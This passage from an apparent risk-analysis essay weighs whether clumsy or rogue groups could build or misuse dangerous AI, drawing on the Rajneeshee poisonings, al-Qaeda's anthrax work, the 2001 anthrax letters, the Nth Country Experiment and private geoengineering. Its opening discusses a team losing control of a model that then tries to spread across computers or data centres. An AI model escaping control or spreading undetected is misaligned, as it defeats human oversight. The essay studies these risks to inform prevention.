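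Incompetence therefore lowers the chance that a group will build a capable system, but raises the chance that it will lose control of any it does build. If an expert team had a 50% chance of building such a system and a 10% chance of then losing control of it, the total risk would be 5%. A clumsy team with a 5% chance of building one and an 80% chance of then losing control would be almost as dangerous, at 4%. Nobody knows the real figures, and the example shows only that a low chance of success does not make a project proportionally safer.

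A group that trains its own model would need an odd mixture of skill and carelessness to cause this kind of accident, and most clumsy groups would not have the skill. The risk is greater when a clumsy group downloads or steals a capable model, because somebody else has already done the difficult part. Even then, the group may damage the model, since careless further training often makes a model worse at things it could do before. Very large models would also have difficulty spreading. Kimi K3 needs about 24 H100s to run comfortably, so it could not spread unnoticed across home computers, and the owners of a data centre might detect it.

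### Other attempts

**The Rajneeshee poisonings.** In 1984 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh wanted to take control of a county in Oregon. Zanders recounts that they brought in thousands of homeless people to vote for their candidates and planned to make other residents too ill to vote. They gave two hostile county commissioners water containing *Salmonella*, a common cause of food poisoning, and in September they contaminated food in local restaurants. The attacks made 751 people ill, but no one died. In October the cult realised that the plot would not change the election and gave up.

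A nurse led the work, using bacteria the commune had bought legally from a medical supplier. Investigators at first suspected poor hygiene among restaurant workers, and the attack was discovered only a year later, when Rajneesh publicly accused his former aides. The Rajneeshees did better with bacteria than Aum because their aim was much more modest. By analogy, the AI projects most likely to succeed are modest ones that use an existing model for a limited crime. But *Salmonella* is easy to grow, so the episode is weak evidence of how the cult would have handled a harder task.

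Zanders also points out that both cults turned to indiscriminate attacks when the authorities threatened their existence. A would-be builder who heard that inspectors were coming might likewise rush to use or release a model. This is a reason to seize the chips and known copies of the model before announcing an investigation.

In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader, wrote that he had become interested in biological weapons only because his enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. He also thought finding a specialist would be quicker and cheaper than having amateurs teach themselves. Al-Qaeda recruited Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist who specialized in food production. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* suggests a chatbot might have helped him learn about anthrax.

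Ahmed bought equipment and looked for a dangerous strain, but there is no public evidence that he got one. Meanwhile al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people with hijacked aircraft. A group that chooses weapons for their results has little reason to persist with one that keeps failing, and the same would probably be true of a costly AI project. But the American invasion of Afghanistan cut the anthrax work short, so nobody can know whether the programme would have failed anyway.

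In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The Justice Department closed its investigation in 2010 and concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army research institute who had killed himself in 2008, had acted alone. If the department was right, one trained employee killed people with anthrax, which Aum failed to do despite its fortune and large staff.

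The scientific evidence for Ivins's guilt is less firm. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) summarises a review by a National Research Council committee. The committee agreed that spores in the letters had genetic similarities to those in a flask at Ivins's institute, which was consistent with the FBI's account. But it found that the FBI had not fully explored other explanations, such as the same genetic changes arising independently. The committee saw no classified material and did not judge whether Ivins was guilty. The Justice Department stood by its conclusion and said it had been preparing to prosecute him when he died.

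To compare this case with Aum, it would help most to know how much skill the attacker needed. According to CIDRAP's *NRC*, the committee found it difficult to draw conclusions about this or about how long the preparation took. The case does suggest that access can make up for a lack of money and helpers. Its closest match in AI is an employee who copies a laboratory's model. Such a person might not be caught quickly. The investigation of the attacker took more than eight years and over 10,000 interviews, and the thief of an AI model could make a great many copies in that time.

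In 1964 Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, began the Nth Country Experiment by asking two young physicists to design an atomic bomb using only public information. A third joined later. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, reports that they finished a plutonium design after about three person-years of work. One of them recalled a Livermore weapons designer saying that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly as large as the one at Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, takes the project's report to mean that nuclear weapon design had essentially no secrets left.

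The physicists had never designed a weapon, so their success counts against the idea that newcomers always need an expert beside them. The laboratory made them communicate with their supervisors in writing so that a supervisor's expression couldn't give them a hint. They did have the advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible, which the scientists of the 1940s did not know. People who try to copy an existing AI model have the same advantage.

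But they were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and the weapons designer doubted that any three physicists could have done it. They also had Livermore's library and computers. And they produced only a design. The project estimated that a reactor and processing plants to make the plutonium would cost $60 million (about $600 million today) and need several hundred staff. Nobody tested whether novices could build and run those plants, which is the kind of task that defeated Aum.

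Access to chips limits who can build a large AI model, much as access to plutonium limits who can build a nuclear weapon. A gifted group could probably work out the model's design from public papers, but it would still need chips to train it. Chips are a weaker barrier, though, because they are sold openly, which plutonium never was.

**Private solar geoengineering.** In 2008 the political scientist David Victor imagined a "Greenfinger", a rich individual who decides alone to cool the planet. The usual proposal is to spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. In 2018 Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated that a global programme would cost an average of about $2.25 billion a year over its first 15 years, which a few of the richest people could afford. They also concluded that the programme could not stay secret, since even the first year would take about 4,000 flights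 by large aircraft at unusual altitudes.

No billionaire has tried. The closest example to Greenfinger is Make Sunsets, a small American company. Its co-founder Luke Iseman released two balloons in Mexico in 2022, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide, without asking permission or checking where they went. The company then sold "cooling credits" to customers. Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments, and the company carried on in the United States.

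Iseman acted alone on a matter that affects everyone, but his balloons were far too small to change the climate. The people rich enough to change it did not try, even though few laws stood in their way. That is mildly reassuring about billionaires and AI, but geoengineering makes nobody rich, whereas AI has attracted several of the richest people in the world. A rogue cooling programme would also be easier to undo than a dangerous AI, because the particles fall out of the air within a few years once the flights stop.

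### How much can so few cases show?

Bleek counts only two known attempts outside governments to make and spread airborne biological weapons or anthrax: Aum's biological programme, which harmed nobody, and the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. He warns against generalising from Aum in particular, because it was such a peculiar group.

Aum's failure alone is weak evidence that similar groups would fail. If such groups succeeded 95% of the time, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance that the first one failed. Even with a success rate of 45%, there would be about the same chance of five failures in a row. The known cases also probably include too many determined groups, because a group that loses interest after a month leaves little evidence.

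Analysts have often overestimated this kind of threat. Zanders complained in 1999 that experts almost took for granted that any group interested in chemical or biological weapons would get and use them. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* describes the smallpox and plague attack scenarios that American officials rehearsed between 1998 and 2005 as somewhere between very exaggerated and hysterical. A cult that announced an interest in AI would deserve attention, but the announcement would be poor evidence that it could build anything.

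The same caution applies to taking reassurance from Aum's failure. All these groups worked before AI could advise them, and none was trying to make something that anyone could copy. Danzig and colleagues can explain why Endo failed, but we can't learn from his case how many people could train a large model from public papers. A government could learn more by repeating the Nth Country Experiment with AI. It could give chips to a few able engineers who had never worked at a leading laboratory and see how far they got. The test would probably overstate what a cult could do, because the participants would have a legal job and nothing to hide.
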